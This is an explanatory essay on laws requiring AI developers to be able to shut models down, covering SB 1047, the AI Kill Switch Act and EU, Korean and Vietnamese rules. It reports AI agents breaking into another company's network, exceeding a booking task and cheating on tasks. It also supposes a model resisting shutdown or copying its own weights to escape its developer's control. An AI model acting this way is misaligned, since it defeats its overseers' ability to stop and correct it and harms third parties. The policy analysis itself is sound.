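# Requirements that AI developers be able to shut their models down, and whether they depend on AI having goals

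## AI systems, and two pictures of what can go wrong with them

A shutdown requirement obliges the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to keep the practical ability to end the model's training, running and use, called halting capability here. The best-known such requirement was in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its most detailed successor is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026. People who favour such rules have different dangers in mind. Some think of a machine that malfunctions, as a lift or a chemical plant can. Others think of software that pursues a goal and might therefore resist being stopped. It is hard to judge whether the case for a shutdown requirement depends on which group is right without knowing what an AI model is and where someone can stop one.

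### Models, weights and the organisations that run them

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as questions into answers. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on instructions that programmers write line by line. Each weight sets the strength of one connection in a network of simple processing units. Developers set the weights by training, in which an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the network's errors on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly by further training on chosen examples (fine-tuning)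 and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Fine-tuning an existing model produces a new set of weights, a derivative of the first.

Running a trained model on a new input is called inference. A chatbot produces every reply this way, using chips that have loaded the model's weights. "Stopping a model" can mean ending a training run, after which the weights no longer change, or ending inference, after which the model produces no more output. In both cases the weights still exist as a file, which does nothing while stored on a disk, but anyone with a copy and enough chips can start the model again.

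People normally use AI systems, which contain more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and access to the web. Deployment means putting a system into operational use, including inside the company that built it. Bengio and colleagues define a developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems. The deployer puts a system into use and is often a different organisation, such as a shop whose customer-service chatbot runs on another company's model. The chips may belong to another firm, a cloud provider. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that none of these actors can ensure on its own that the more autonomous systems are reliable and secure. A duty on the developer alone therefore covers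 only the shutdowns the developer can carry out.

Their number depends mainly on who holds the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps them on computers that it owns or rents, and customers send their requests over the internet. If the developer cuts the service, nobody gets an answer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's network in July 2026, their weights never left OpenAI's own machines, so someone could have unplugged those machines as a last resort. That would not be enough if someone had copied the weights elsewhere.

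The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file for download. It can still switch off its own copies, but not anyone else's, and Bengio and colleagues state that such models cannot be recalled once released. Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most advanced models, depending on the capability.

### From output to action

A chatbot produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An AI agent acts largely without that person. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) defines an agentic system as one with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Perez distinguishes these systems by their direct access to tools, such as files, browsers and outside services.

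The model itself still only produces output. An ordinary program, which engineers call a harness or scaffolding, carries out the actions. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Newport describes how the two work together. The harness writes a prompt describing the task and sends it to a large language model (a model trained on text), which returns a suggested next step. The harness carries out the suggestion as best it can, then sends a new prompt that includes what happened. The model has no memory between prompts, so the harness has to supply the relevant history every time. The loop can run for days. It can also start further loops to handle parts of the task, so one instruction from a user may start many loops.

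This division of labour is useful to anyone who wants to stop an agent. Perez explains that when a user asks for an email to be sent, the model only produces a request, and the program that holds the email account determines whether the message goes out. That program is conventional software, so it can be stopped by revoking its password or digital key, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. In real products, several programs usually share this role, so anyone trying to stop the agent has to stop all of them and could miss one.

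A bakery might use an agent to answer its email and order its supplies. On Monday morning, the model's output calls for ordering 400 kilograms of flour instead of the 40 the bakery needs, and for emailing a customer to cancel Saturday's wedding cake. The harness places the order through the bakery's account at the mill, sends the email, and queues a second message for noon. At ten o'clock the owner notices, and the developer stops the model, which produces no more output. But the mill has already accepted the order and charged the card, and the customer has read the email and may already be calling another bakery. The queued message still goes out at noon, because the harness can send a written message without the model. Revoking the harness's access to the email account would have stopped that message. The owner still has to call the mill and the customer, because neither measure can undo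 the flour order or the first email.

Cases like this have already occurred. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that when a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, it booked classes several weeks beyond the permitted period and removed another person from the waiting list. Switching the assistant off afterwards would not have restored that person's place.

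Typing "stop" is different, because the message is one more input to the model, and what happens next depends on the model's output. Perez concludes that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, and that a stop has to rely on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or bypass. How much it matters that the agent cannot interfere with the controls depends on one's view of what agents are.

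### The tool picture

On the tool picture, AI systems cause harm as other machines do, through faults, misuse and bad design. Newport, a forceful proponent of this view, starts from how language models are trained. A model learns to guess missing words in text, so it tends to produce plausible output that could have appeared in its training data. That output need not be true or permitted. In a chatbot, this leads to annoying errors such as invented quotations. If the same model runs in a loop, unsupervised for days, in a harness with hacking tools, it leads to break-ins. Post-training helps, but Newport thinks it is far too crude to instil a complicated sense of human norms.

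Newport's comparison is a dog with a weedwhacker strapped to it. If the dog jumps the fence and damages the neighbours' cars, nobody concludes that the dog has gone rogue, because the owner did something stupid. Newport adds that other powerful systems, such as Tesla's driving software and the protein-folding program AlphaFold, don't raise the same worry. On this view, the problem lies in one way of building AI, and the remedies are the usual ones for dangerous products. Companies should stop running unsupervised loops with powerful tools, and regulators should constrain the companies and make them liable for the damage.

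*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives a broader version of the picture. Its examples of "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

Newport's account of the mechanism is incomplete, because guessing missing words describes only pre-training. One common form of reinforcement learning, as Bengio and colleagues explain, rewards a model for output that passes an objective check, such as a correct piece of mathematics. This training favours whatever gets the result, so a model trained this way may do more than drift into odd but plausible text. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Tuquero that developers train some agents to be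 highly persistent and sometimes set them impossible tasks, and that in some of those cases the agents looked for ways to cheat. A defender of the tool picture can accept this and call it another design fault, but the comparison with a dog jumping a fence then fits much less well.

### The agent picture

On the agent picture, some AI systems pursue goals and may therefore act to prevent their own shutdown. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is among its best-known proponents. He told Tuquero that the recent hacking by agents was in essence "no different from a chess program beating me at chess", since both involve a program pursuing its objectives.

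A chess program selects moves by where they lead. It defends its queen because losing the queen makes a win less likely, and no one supposes that it is fond of the queen. A program with a task outside the chessboard may select actions in the same way, and being switched off would leave its task unfinished. It may then select an action that keeps it running, provided that it has some representation of the shutdown and some means of interfering with it. A chess program has neither. Perez contrasts older machinery, such as a train that resists stopping only through its momentum, with a sufficiently capable agent, which can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat that mechanism.

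"Resistance", the usual word for such conduct, here means only behaviour by a system that makes a shutdown less likely to succeed. It does not require a mind or imply fear, desire or awareness. The definition covers a utility that automatically restarts any process that ends, as well as an agent that rewrites a shutdown command in order to finish its task. Maarten Sap, also of Carnegie Mellon, told Tuquero that agents go rogue for various reasons and that sentience is not one of them, which is consistent with both pictures.

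The two sides disagree about how far it is legitimate to describe AI systems as having goals. In a follow-up essay, *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, Newport objects to commentators who read a model's printed reasoning as the record of a plot. Studies have found that this text may be unrelated to how the model reached its answer, and a model that has absorbed many stories about murderous computers is liable to reproduce them when a prompt mentions AI. This is a strong objection to inferring a malicious personality from a transcript. It is a weaker objection to Russell, whose claim concerns the actions a program selects, not the text it prints alongside them. A reader who replied to Newport made a good case that describing the agents as having goals summarises a mass of detail in a form that yields testable predictions, for example that they would have skipped many of their actions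 if there had been no chance of a check on how they got their answers.

Both sides can cite the same event as evidence. Newport attributes the July break-in to spectacular negligence. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards, but holds that describing the episode as anything other than a misaligned AI going rogue misses the point ("misaligned" means inclined to use its abilities against human intentions). The two sides disagree less about what happened than about what to expect next time, particularly when somebody tries to halt the system. On the tool picture, the system may have faults, but the prospect of a halt doesn't cause them, just as a worn brake doesn't fail because a driver is about to use it. On the agent picture, that prospect may itself change what the system does.

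The phrase "kill switch" can obscure this difference, because a person who expects malfunctions and a person who expects resistance can both call for a law that requires one. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) explains that a company would disable or throttle a number of technical processes rather than flip a physical switch, and that some people fear models may one day become sophisticated enough to bypass these measures. The two people may therefore have different reasons for requiring that a developer can stop its model, and they may want different kinds of switch.

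## What SB 1047 meant by a full shutdown

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the Assembly passed it on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. As passed, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024) applied only to "covered models". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of a covered model was also covered if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In its analysis for a June hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the 10^26 threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used to train any model then in existence.

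### The duty in the final text

Proposed section 22602(k) defined a full shutdown as the "cessation of operation" of the training of a covered model, a covered model controlled by a developer, and all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer. Derivatives included unmodified copies, such as a duplicate on a second server; copies with too little fine-tuning to count as new covered models; and copies combined with other software, such as a copy built into an agent. The definition covered only operation, so the developer could keep the weights on a disk.

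Section 22603(a)(2)(A) required the developer to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began to train the model. The timing makes sense because the developer might need to stop a training run. The bill did not specify a time limit for "promptly" or require a trial shutdown. Developers had to consider industry best practice and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. From 2026, an outside auditor would also have checked their compliance every year, following regulations from the state's Government Operations Agency and best practice among auditors. The bill set no standard for the speed or reliability of a shutdown, but one could have come from those sources.

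Section 22603(a)(2)(B) required a developer enacting a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that stopping the model or particular derivatives would disrupt critical infrastructure. This meant systems whose failure would badly damage security, the economy, public health or safety in the state. If a water company relied on the model, the developer would have had to consider the water supply before shutting the model down. The provision did not forbid a shutdown in such a case, and the developer still had to be able to carry one out.

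The bill left developers to set the conditions under which they had to shut a model down. Section 22603(a)(3)(H) required a developer to describe those conditions in detail in a written safety and security protocol before training. Section 22603(a)(4) also required it to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol as written, so a developer that wrote "we will shut the model down if we find it copying its own weights" would have been obliged to do so. A developer could also have written something much weaker. The main checks on this were that the developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and that a court deciding whether it had taken reasonable care could compare its protocol with those of similar developers.

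Section 22604 placed a parallel duty on the operators of large computing clusters. When a customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that customer was using to train or run models.

### How the clause changed between drafts

The shutdown duty in the bill as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was far broader in one way but narrower in another, because it could lapse. A developer needed the capability only until it could make a "positive safety determination", a finding that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability. Hazardous capabilities included enabling weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage,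 and damage on the same scale by a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. A developer could make this determination by showing, for example, that the model would perform worse on all relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities.

In the version of 16 April, the California Legislature renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" but did not change the definition of full shutdown. Opponents reasonably objected that the arrangement asked developers to assess a model before it existed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had answered that developers only had to determine whether they could make the finding, and that most probably could not make it before training. In June the Assembly committee removed the exemption, reasoning that because the bill treated models above a certain size as inherently risky, it made little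 sense to excuse some of them entirely. The shutdown duty then applied to every covered model, whatever the developer's tests had found.

The February draft was broader in the copies it covered. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all copies and derivatives, on every computer and storage device in the custody, control or possession of "a person", a term that included any individual or company. The drafters narrowed this in stages:

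- On 5 June the California Legislature replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models that people used under a licence the licensor had neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately, which describes the usual licence for downloadable weights.
- The Assembly committee's rewrite, published for the hearing on 18 June, dropped the exclusion for licences and limited the derivatives to those "controlled by a developer". It left the phrase "a covered model" without that limit. It also defined a full shutdown as stopping "any of" the listed items, so that, read literally, a developer could have complied by being able to end training alone.
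- By 22 August the California Legislature had changed "any of" to "all of", applied "controlled by a developer" to the model as well as its derivatives, and added the instruction about critical infrastructure.

The drafts that the two committees analysed in April and June would have let a court order a full shutdown in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill mentioned only injunctions in general.

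### The dispute over open weights

The phrase "controlled by a developer" came out of a dispute about open-weight models. In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers would have to build full shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they could not control, which would impede open source (CalChamber, 2024). The argument about shutdown was that the bill would require a developer to be able to stop every copy of its model. Since nobody can stop a copy that a stranger has downloaded, a developer that published the weights of a covered model would break the law.

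The second premise is true, and the February wording supported the first, since every computer is in some person's possession. The Senate Judiciary Committee read the duty as broadly as the bill's critics did. Its analysis called the duty a "kill switch" and described it as the ability to stop all copies and derivatives on all computers and storage devices.

Wiener replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's possession. In remarks in Transformer's *Wiener*, he promised amendments to make this clear. CalChamber found the first attempt, the licence exclusion of 5 June, hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly committee then produced the simpler formula and explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy"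 because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

This answered the argument about shutdown, but opponents kept making it. In August, THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) quoted a statement from the AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, saying that the bill would affect the open-source community "dramatically" because it required a full shutdown capability. The statement described the models covered by the bill partly by their "similar performance" on undefined benchmarks. The legislature had removed that test on 5 June, so the AI Alliance was criticising an earlier draft.

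Other objections from the same side remained after the bill was rewritten. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all support open-source AI, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they shared the aim of responsible development but the bill still needed changes to avoid harming the open-source community. A letter on the website of the House Science Committee Democrats warned that companies would release fewer models if the law held the original developer liable for others' misuse. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, which publishes the weights of its own models, told legislators the bill would "jeopardize open-source models".

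The final text gave these critics some grounds, though in section 22603(c) rather than the shutdown clause. That section prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties. Unlike the shutdown clause, it included derivatives outside the developer's control. A developer publishing weights therefore did not need to be able to shut down downloaded copies, but it did have to consider beforehand what people might do with them. Nobody could recall those copies, which would presumably have counted against release.

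### Five copies of one model

The bill's definitions do not include "controlled". A sensible reading is that a developer controls a copy if it runs the computers or accounts on which the copy operates, or has the right to direct whoever does. The word cannot simply mean "able to stop", because the duty would then require only that a developer be able to stop whatever it could already stop. Suppose a developer has trained a covered model, and copies of it now run in five places.

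The developer clearly controls the hosted copy and must be able to stop it, along with any copies its own staff use. A full shutdown would still not stop an email that a customer's harness had already queued, as in the bakery example.

The developer has also published the weights, and a university runs a downloaded copy on its own machines. The developer does not control this copy, so it can comply fully with the shutdown duty while the copy keeps running. If the university fine-tuned the copy heavily enough to produce a new covered model, the university would become a developer and would need its own shutdown capability. If it did less fine-tuning or none, nobody would have a duty to be able to shut the copy down.

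If a thief copied the weights to a server abroad, the developer might still own them in law, but it would not run the server and could not direct the thief. If a court took "controlled" to include ownership, the developer would have a duty it could not perform. Other parts of the bill suit this case better. Section 22603(a)(1) required protection against unauthorised access, including by sophisticated attackers. Section 22603(g) required the developer to report a theft to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

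The hardest case to decide from the text is a bank that runs a copy in its own account with a cloud provider, under a contract with the developer. If the developer administers the account, or the copy cannot start without a key that the developer renews each day, it seems fair to call the copy controlled. If the bank received the weights as a file and manages everything itself, the developer has at most a right to sue. Some contracts fall between these, letting the developer demand that the bank stop the copy but giving it no technical means of stopping it. The June draft with the licence exclusion would have settled more of this, because it covered computers belonging to cluster operators and excluded only licences that the parties had not negotiated separately. Under the final text, a developer could reduce the number of copies it had to be able to stop by handing more of them over completely.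 The cluster operator's duty covers the bank's copy only if the bank uses enough computing power to train a covered model, and running one may take far less.

The model made the last copy without any person's help. While working as an agent, it gained access to an outside server, copied its own weights there and started running them. (This did not happen in the break-in of July 2026, when the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines.) The new copy is a derivative under the bill, whose definition includes unmodified copies. But the developer does not run the server and has no contract with its owner, so it does not control the copy. The developer could therefore carry out a full shutdown, as the bill defines it, by stopping the original and every other copy on its own machines, even if the escaped copy kept running.

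If AI systems are tools, this gap is one of several and probably not the largest. Copies leave a developer's control mostly because people publish, sell or steal them. A program can also spread itself without pursuing any goal, as computer worms do. If AI systems are agents with goals of their own, escaped copies are the most important gap, because copying its weights beyond the developer's reach is one of the more effective ways a system could keep itself running. The developer would then lose control through the same behaviour that made a shutdown urgent.

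Broader wording would not have solved this problem. The February definition, read literally, covered all five copies, including the escaped one, because the outside server belongs to somebody, but it would not have given the developer any way to stop that copy. A shutdown duty can only work on an escaping model before it escapes, so the speed of the shutdown and the security of the weights matter more than the definition.

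The wording does matter in a related case, where a model stays on the developer's own servers but interferes with the commands meant to stop it. If "controlled" meant effective command over the model's behaviour, the developer could argue that it had lost control and so had no duty. The word should instead refer to running the computers, in which case the developer still controls the model and has failed to maintain the required shutdown capability.

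### Autonomous conduct and escape

The shutdown clause does not refer to autonomous conduct or escape. It applies equally to a model that malfunctions, one that a criminal is misusing, and one that acts against its developer. It does not require the shutdown to work if the model interferes with it.

Other parts of the final bill do mention autonomous behavior and intent. Section 22602(c) listed the "artificial intelligence safety incidents" that a developer had to report within 72 hours. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape of the model weights", in both cases only if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under section 22602(g)(1)(C), critical harms included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, resulting from a model's conduct with limited human oversight. The conduct had to be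 something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Because this test applied the mental state to a hypothetical human, the drafters did not have to decide whether a model can intend anything.

Earlier drafts went further than the final bill in guarding against the model itself. The bill as introduced told developers not to begin training if there was an unreasonable risk that "the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. It also required their security measures to prevent the escape of model weights. The drafts required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards and capabilities periodically, as far as was reasonably necessary to ensure that "the covered model or its users" could not remove or bypass them. Those capabilities included the shutdown, so this provision seems to have required a shutdown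 that the model could not remove or bypass. The final bill made the review annual and dropped the words about bypassing, the reference to the model itself causing harm, and the mention of escape in the security duty. It required developers to report an escape and to take reasonable care in general against critical harms, but it did not specifically tell them to design the shutdown for a model that might work against it.

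People on both sides nevertheless discussed the bill as if rogue AI were its main subject. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill, complained to the Senate Judiciary Committee about "imagined threats of machines run amok". The Assembly committee, which supported it, wrote that developers needed shutdown capabilities only for "rogue models they themselves control". The phrase is odd, because a developer would no longer control a model that had fully gone rogue. In its findings at the start of the bill, the legislature warned of a more ordinary danger, that AI without proper human controls might "be used to create novel threats", such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.

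### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). His main objection was that the bill selected models by the size and cost of their training rather than by the risk of their actual uses. That objection would apply equally to a bill with no shutdown clause, and it isn't a reason to reject the shutdown requirement or the definition of full shutdown. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Newsom then convened a working group to develop "workable guardrails" from an empirical analysis of the most advanced models and their risks, and Wiener introduced a successor bill, SB 53, which wrote companies' voluntary commitments into law.

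## Halting duties and promises since SB 1047

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto reported in June 2025. According to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, they wanted to keep SB 1047's whistleblower protections, but their report does not mention a kill switch. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, does not require one. The idea returned in the summer of 2026, first in Congress and then in an order from Newsom. By then, people were using "kill switch" to mean at least four different things.

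### Four meanings of "kill switch"

Suppose a model that a company hosts for a thousand customers starts sending their files to an outside server. The company has a halting capability if its engineers can in practice stop the model. It has a duty to halt if a law or other binding rule requires it to stop the model in such a case. A public authority has a power to order a halt if it can legally make the company stop the model. The company may also have made a promise to withhold, which is a commitment not to develop or release a model whose risks are too high. That promise applies before release, so it doesn't help once customers are using the model.

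Any of these can exist without the others. A company may be able to stop its model but have no obligation to, and the revenue it would lose during a shutdown gives it a reason to wait. An official may have the power to order a halt that the company cannot carry out. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* calls this "a paper control".

Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The coding is presumably rough, but if it is about right, a law that only requires a shutdown switch would do more about agents than about a chatbot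 that gives false medical advice, because somebody could already have switched the chatbot off but was not required to.

Most of the main instruments contain only one or two of the four.

| Instrument | Status | Halting capability | Duty to halt | Power to order a halt | Promise to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes | On conditions the developer writes | Court injunctions only | No, but a ban on risky releases |
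| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act and code of practice (EU) | Law, with a voluntary code | For high-risk uses | For deployers | Yes | In the code |
| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (Korea) | Law | Ministry may specify it | No | Yes | No |
| Law on Artificial Intelligence (Vietnam) | Law | Implied | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Risk Management Framework (US) | Voluntary | Yes | No | No | No |
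| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York) | Law | No | No | No | No |
| Newsom's expert recommendations (California) | Proposal | Yes | Through company protocols | Yes | No |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No | No | No | Yes |

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One reason Lieu gives for the bill in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* is that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention". Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, supports the bill. He wanted a guarantee that companies can stop a system that breaks down, does great damage or "slips out of human control",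 which covers both AI as a tool and AI as an agent.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the market price of cloud computing. A company would have duties if it met three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
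- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

A company that offers the system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

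SB 1047 had no revenue test, and it bound the developer before training began. The federal bill would place no duties on a company with an enormous model but no customers. A company that already qualifies through an older product would presumably have to be able to stop its unreleased models too, because the duty extends to any "covered technology of such covered entity", but the wording could be clearer. This matters in practice because one of the models in the July break-in was unreleased.

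Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to make rules requiring each company to maintain the technical ability to stop inference, end users' access, shut the system down, and suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as risky. The last of these has no counterpart in SB 1047. If one customer were using a model to attack a hospital, the company could cut off that customer without interrupting service for everyone else.

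The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives does not mention training, the first item in SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown. Its requirement to be able to "shut down such technology" may cover a training run, but the bill does not define the phrase. It also omits SB 1047's limit to copies "controlled by a developer". The Secretary would have to consider how companies make their weights available when updating the definitions, so CISA would have to decide hard cases, such as a bank running its own copy of a model.

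The Secretary would also have to consider, though not necessarily adopt, a graduated scale of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk. The first is throttling the model by running it more slowly, restricting users' access or giving it fewer chips. The next steps are disabling one of the system's capabilities, suspending the system and shutting it down. The last is moving whatever depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version, so that a water company that relied on the model, for example, could run on last year's version. Within 180 days of enactment, CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting a system down, so the binding rule could come three months before the guidance on how to meet it.

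Under these provisions, a company has to stop something only if the Secretary issues an emergency order. The Secretary may do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, a term that includes both interference with a shutdown and accidents that cause great harm. The order must be proportionate to the incident and can require any of the four actions. The sponsors' press release, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes this as a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower because the incident must already have happened, so an alarming test result would not be enough.

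A company that receives an order must, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), notify operators and users as far as it can, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and report to Congress. Requiring companies to keep the weights is sensible, because deleting the model would destroy evidence of what went wrong and make it impossible to undo the halt if the order proved mistaken. However, while the weights exist, someone could steal them or start the model again.

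The appeal timetable favours the government. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and it must obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia to review the order.

Violating the emergency provisions could cost a company up to $20 million a day, so ignoring an order for the week it may take to get an answer would risk $140 million. Other violations, such as lacking one of the four capabilities, could cost up to $2 million a day, or $730 million over a year, which is more than the revenue that brings a company under the bill. Before imposing either penalty, the Secretary must give the company reasonable notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and must weigh any good-faith efforts to comply. A trivial or technical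 violation does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

The AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as H.R. 9917 and has not become law. If it is still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Newer proposals already compete with it, including the SAFE AI Act, which three other House members outlined on 19 November. That act would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI rightly complains that the published summary does not specify what evidence would meet that standard. The AI Kill Switch Act looks more concrete because it lists the incidents that would justify an order.

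The US government has brought about a halt without such a law. Perez recounts that on 12 June 2026 it used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it used its own halting capability to withdraw both models from everyone, and it did not restore full access until 1 July.

### What other laws and standards require

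Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may run again.

The European Union's AI Act has three relevant provisions, which bind different people. Article 14(4)(e) covers high-risk systems, a category that depends mainly on use and includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. The provider must design such a system so that the person overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A safe state is one in which the stopped system, and whatever depends on it, causes no further harm. Switching off may be enough for a program that sorts job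 applications but not for one that balances an electricity grid, and the Act leaves designers to work out what a safe state requires. Because the duty depends on use, it avoids the main objection in Newsom's veto message, but it doesn't cover a powerful general-purpose model that nobody has put to a high-risk use.

Article 26(5) places a duty to halt on the deployer. Suppose a bank uses a credit-scoring system as instructed and has reason to think that it endangers people's rights, perhaps because it keeps rejecting sound applicants from one district. The bank must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use of the system. This is a much smaller event than a full shutdown, because the system keeps running for every other bank, and it is probably much more likely. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed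 in late 2025 to postpone them.

The third provision, Article 93(1)(c), is the one that covers the largest models. It lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not require the provider to have built anything that would make a withdrawal quick, and a recall could not reach the downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

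The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models fills part of that gap. Companies can use it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act's binding duties on risk. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to develop, release or use a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Otherwise, they agree to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The code therefore contains a promise to withhold and something close to a duty to halt, though each company judges for itself whether the risks are acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

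Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization predates the current concern about AI agents. It is one of the few laws to use the term "emergency shutdown", meaning an urgent stop from outside the system. The science ministry may include the means for such a shutdown among the safety measures it specifies. Under Article 60, the head of a central government agency may also ask a system's developer or provider to carry out an emergency shutdown if this is necessary to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body. The developer or provider must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. The request depends on the danger to people, so nobody has to establish why the system is behaving as it is.

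Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, which the National Assembly passed in December 2025, comes closest to a plain duty to halt. Under Article 12, when a system causes a serious incident, its developer and provider must urgently take technical measures to fix, suspend or withdraw it, and must notify the authorities, who can also demand a suspension or withdrawal. The law does not explicitly require a tested means of stopping the system, but a developer without one could hardly comply. SB 1047, by contrast, required developers to have the means to shut a model down but let them write the conditions for using it.

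The nearest thing to a national standard on shutdown in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. Item MANAGE 2.4 calls for organisations to have mechanisms, and people with clear responsibility, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or results are inconsistent with their intended use. This wording fits a malfunctioning system. It would also cover a system that resisted its operators, since nobody intends that use, but it doesn't specify that the mechanism might then need to be stronger. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider NIST's guidance, but in 2024 they would have found little detail there.

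### Reporting instead of halting in California and New York

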